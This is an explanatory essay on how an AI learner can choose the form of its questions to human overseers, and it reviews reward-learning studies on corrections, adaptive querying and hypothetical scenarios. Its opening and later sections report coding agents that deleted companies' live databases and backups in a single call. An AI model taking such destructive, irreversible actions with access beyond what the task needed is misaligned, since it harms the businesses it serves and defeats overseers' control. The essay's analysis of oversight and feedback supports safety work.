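Most of the selection rules so far determine only what a question is about and keep its form fixed, usually as a choice between two options. But an overseer can also approve an action, correct it or state a rule, and these answers differ in how informative they are and how much work they take.

In April 2026 a programming agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. According to the founder's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent did this with a single call to the company's cloud provider. The outage lasted 30 hours. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* adds that the agent had access to live systems during a routine task.

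A learner could ask about such a deletion in at least six forms:

| Form | Question to the overseer |
| --- | --- |
| Comparison | Which is better: deleting the old database and building a new one, or building a new one and keeping the old? |
| Approval | May the agent run this command, which deletes the database "orders"? |
| Correction | The agent was about to delete "orders". What should it do instead? |
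| Critique | Here are the 40 commands from this session. Which were good and which were bad? |
| Rule | When, if ever, may the agent delete a database? |
| Invented scenario | Suppose the agent takes the live database for a test copy and is about to delete it. Is this good, neutral or unsafe? |

The next table compares them. An invented scenario can also take the form of a comparison, a correction or a critique.

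| Form | What one answer can rule out | Cost to the overseer | Can it reach a danger that hasn't occurred? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison | Any set of weights that ranks the two options the other way | A few seconds | Only if one option contains it |
| Approval | One action in one situation | A few seconds and an interruption | Only once the agent proposes it |
| Correction | The action it replaces, and possibly others | Watching the agent and knowing a better action | Only just before it happens |
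| Critique | Several actions in one session | A minute or more | Not from a record of real events |
| Rule | Every action the rule forbids | Thinking through the exceptions | Yes, if the overseer thinks of it |
| Invented scenario | An action in a situation nobody has seen | Seconds to judge, but someone has to build the scenario | Yes, if the generator can produce it |

### What one answer rules out

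Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, put several kinds of answer into the same terms. If people never make mistakes, each answer implies that one course of action is at least as good as another:

w · (Φ(preferred) − Φ(rejected)) ≥ 0

Here w is the list of weights, and Φ adds up the features of all the events in a course of action, with later events counting slightly less. A comparison, a correction or an emergency stop gives one such inequality. A demonstration gives many, because the person could have done something else at every step.

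A single comparison may reveal very little about how bad a severe hazard is. Suppose deleting the database would save two hours of work and the overseer prefers to keep it. The learner can conclude only that losing the database is at least as bad as two extra hours of work. To learn from one comparison that the loss is worse than 10,000 hours of work, the learner would have to offer something worth 10,000 hours. The learner can avoid this problem by asking the overseer directly how bad the loss would be, though the answer may be a rough guess.

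In a small simulated grid, five demonstrations left the least ambiguity about the weights and five emergency stops left the most. With unlimited answers, comparisons left the least ambiguity, because they can cover any pair of courses of action. An overseer who answers ten questions a day is much closer to the five-answer case.

In a grid with lava, randomly chosen stops gave the learner more information than randomly chosen comparisons. The stops clustered just before the agent entered the lava, while two random paths rarely differed in whether they touched it. Two random coding sessions will likewise rarely differ in whether one of them destroyed a database.

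Larian and colleagues also prove that even unlimited, perfect answers in one environment can leave the weights ambiguous if another environment offers choices that the first one lacks. For example, if every database in a test system is easy to restore, no answer about that system shows how bad it would be to lose data permanently.

The timing of a correction is also informative. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) studied 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot's movements, using two sets of comparisons. The first set assumed that the corrected movement was better than the planned one. The second assumed that the robot's behavior had been getting worse before the person stepped in, in some versions after an early improvement. The first set was better for inferring the person's goal, and the second was good for predicting when people would intervene.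 Using both sets worked well for both purposes.

If an overseer lets 30 commands run and stops the 31st, the learner can infer that something went wrong shortly before the stop. It should be more careful about what it infers from the command the overseer substitutes. Wang treats a correction as better than the robot's plan but not necessarily the best option. If the overseer renames an old database instead of deleting it, for example, archiving it might still be better.

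### Adaptive feedback selection

Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, let the learner choose the form of its questions as well as their subject. Their robot knows its task but not which actions have harmful side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way to a goal. It learns to predict whether an action's side effects are absent, mild or severe:

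1. Group situations that have similar features.
2. Choose situations to ask about, called critical states. Take more from groups where the latest feedback differed most from the model's earlier predictions, and at least one from every group.
3. Pick the form with the highest score and use it for all the chosen situations.
4. Retrain the model on the answers and repeat until the budget runs out.

The score for each form is

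score = ψ / (V × C) + √(ln t / n)

ψ is the probability that the person will answer in that form, and C is the cost of an answer. V is the mismatch that remained between the feedback and the model's predictions after the robot last used the form. In the second term, t is the number of the current round and n is how often the robot has received this form, so rarely used forms get a bonus.

For example, suppose people answer 90% of approval questions, at a cost of 1, and the remaining mismatch V is 0.5. The first term is then 0.9 / (0.5 × 1) = 1.8. If people answer 60% of requests for corrections, at a cost of 3, and V is 0.1, the first term is 0.6 / (0.1 × 3) = 2. The robot would ask for corrections unless the bonus favored approvals. Anand and Saisubramanian call V the information gain and say their method maximizes it. But the printed formula divides by V, so it favors forms whose answers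 the model already reproduces well.

In four simulated tasks, the method caused about as little harm as the best alternative, or less. The alternatives included always choosing the form of feedback that took people the least effort and always choosing the one they were most likely to answer. In a navigation task where some harm was unavoidable, the average cost of a trip was 49, compared with 36 for a robot that ignored side effects and 51 for one that knew about all of them.

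When only one form of feedback was used, corrections reduced harm with the fewest questions, but they require constant supervision. Approvals needed many more. When two forms were combined, the best order varied between tasks. By contrast, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) proves that asking for demonstrations first and comparisons afterward gives at least as much information as the reverse order. The proof covers only those two forms and assumes a particular model of how people give demonstrations.

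All the tests of adaptive feedback selection assumed that answers are immediate and accurate. A severe side effect counted only twice as much as a mild one, so the results don't show how the method would handle catastrophes. The method would also group live and test databases together if the features didn't distinguish them.

After a plain refusal, the robot treats the action as severe because it has no other information. In the annotated version, the person also says whether the harm would be mild or severe. Overseers could easily adopt this practice, since adding "and we couldn't undo it" to a refusal takes little extra time and reveals much more about what matters most.

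The effort assigned to each type of feedback in these tests was an assumption. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) compared the workload reported by 12 people who answered comparisons with that reported by 12 others who physically guided a robot arm. Comparisons scored 17 and guiding the arm scored 24, a difference that could be due to chance. Without physical effort, the scores were 20 and 23. The groups were too small to show whether comparisons take much less mental effort.

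Merker and colleagues also found that telling people which feature to focus on improved what the robot learned and reduced their workload. But in simulations where earlier teaching had neglected one feature, the benefit peaked after a few questions and then declined. The answers showed how people felt about that feature but not how to weigh it against the others. An overseer could therefore start by checking actions only for possible data loss and later judge them as a whole.

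### Judging behavior before it happens

With most of these forms, the agent has to come close to deleting a database before anyone is asked about it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, gave an early method for avoiding this, called ReQueST. It uses a model of how the environment responds to actions to invent behavior, which a person then labels as good, neutral or unsafe. It searches for four kinds:

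- behavior on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees
- behavior with the highest predicted reward, to find harmful actions that the learner wrongly likes
- behavior with the lowest predicted reward, to collect more examples of danger
- behavior unlike anything the person has labeled.

The second kind can expose confident errors. For example, an overseer could ask to see the plans the learner rates most highly for freeing up disk space. If one of them deletes the backups, the overseer can object before any agent tries it.

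The researchers tested ReQueST with simulated users. In one test, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a trap. It started far from the trap during training and close to it afterward. ReQueST learned to recognize every unsafe position without visiting any, and its agent never entered the trap. Agents that learned only from real behavior failed 75% of the time. When the starting point stayed the same, ReQueST did no better than the other methods, and sometimes worse. Its advantage came from asking about situations that training didn't reach, which would also be necessary for a new kind of catastrophe. But this test was easy in one respect, because every situation was just a position on a square.

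There is also a tradeoff between making scenarios informative and making them realistic. In a car-racing game, realistic scenes worked best, and unrealistic ones were hard to interpret. Removing the search for low-reward behavior did the most harm in this game, because without it the car rarely left the road.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried ReQueST with real people. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring a game world with a cliff edge to provide data for a simulator. They then spent ten hours judging simulated clips by drawing a curve of how good each moment was. The method led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than ordinary reinforcement learning, and most of the remaining falls were accidents by the contractors.

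Removing every exploration run that included a fall made no significant difference to the trained agent's safety. The simulator therefore didn't need examples of falls, presumably because people could give low ratings to moments when the agent got too close to the edge. But its training data did need to include the edge. Similarly, a simulator whose training data never included a live password in a test folder might not generate one.

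Exploring took 16 times as long as judging. A language model could write scenarios for a programming agent much faster, but someone would still have to check that they were realistic.

Merker and colleagues showed people simulated movements because a real robot can't safely perform arbitrary ones, and a safety filter would leave only acceptable movements to compare. They cite earlier work in which reward models trained on such filtered data gave too much reward to behavior that people reject. A learner whose overseers see only commands that have passed a safety check may have the same problem.

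### Gaps in hypothetical cases and rules

People may answer differently when nothing is at stake. A developer with a deadline loses time by refusing a real deletion, but not by refusing an imaginary one. Neither these studies nor Anthropic's trial compared the same people's answers to the same question with and without real consequences, so they don't show how large any difference is.

A scenario can also give away its own answer. Almost anyone will say that an agent shouldn't delete a live database it has mistaken for a test copy, so the learner probably predicts that answer already. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, Antipov (2026) reports that an agent running Claude Opus 5 made this mistake in July 2026, and that backups restored only part of the data. An agent that knows it mustn't delete live data can still fail to recognize it. To test whether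 the agent can recognize live data, the scenario should show the command and the surrounding files without saying which database is live.

Rules have the same weakness. The rule "Never delete production data" works only if the agent knows what counts as production. "Delete a database only if it has a backup" would have allowed the PocketOS deletion, because the database had backups until the same call erased them. Removing the agent's access to live systems would have prevented the deletion without relying on the agent's judgment.

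Rules can nevertheless teach a lot. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes statements about features from judgments of particular cases, and notes that such statements can concern hypothetical outcomes. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared six types of simulated feedback in ten environments. Descriptions of groups of similar cases, and comparisons between such groups, generally gave the best results. But the simulated descriptions reported the true average reward of each group, and an average can hide a rare disaster. If 999 deletions are harmless and one costs $1 million, the average cost is only $1,000.

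A mistake in a rule also affects every case the rule covers. Suppose overseers are wrong 5% of the time and a rule covers 1,000 decisions a day. If they judged each decision separately and their mistakes were independent, they would make about 50 errors a day on average, and an average of 64 on the worst 5% of days. A single rule with a 5% chance of being wrong in every case also causes 50 errors a day on average, but in the worst 5% of outcomes, when the rule is wrong, it causes 1,000 a day.

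Generalizing a permission is more dangerous than generalizing a refusal. According to Anthropic, most of the broad permissions that Claude Code users had written by June 2026 covered any program in a language such as Python. A Python program can do practically anything, including deleting a database, so such a rule allows almost as much as permission to run any command, although it looks narrower. In automatic mode, Claude Code ignores these broad permissions, but users can add rules about what it must never do.

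It therefore makes sense to apply refusals broadly and permissions narrowly, as long as refusals don't block too much useful work. Before adopting a permission, the learner could find the most harmful actions it would allow and ask overseers about a few of them. If the learner can ask ten questions a day, one rule and four such checks would use half of them, but the rule might then settle thousands of decisions.

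### Plans and single commands

Reviewing a plan lets an overseer judge many actions before any happens. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, though the number of steps in a plan could alone explain this gap. If users had a 3% chance of objecting to each step, independently of the others, they would reject about 39% of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97^16 ≈ 0.39). They may also reject a plan because they want a different design, not because it is dangerous.

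A company could test whether people notice more dangers in plans than in single requests by planting the same dangerous action in some of each. Even careful readers would catch only the dangers that appear in the plan, and an agent that deletes a database by mistake may never have planned to.
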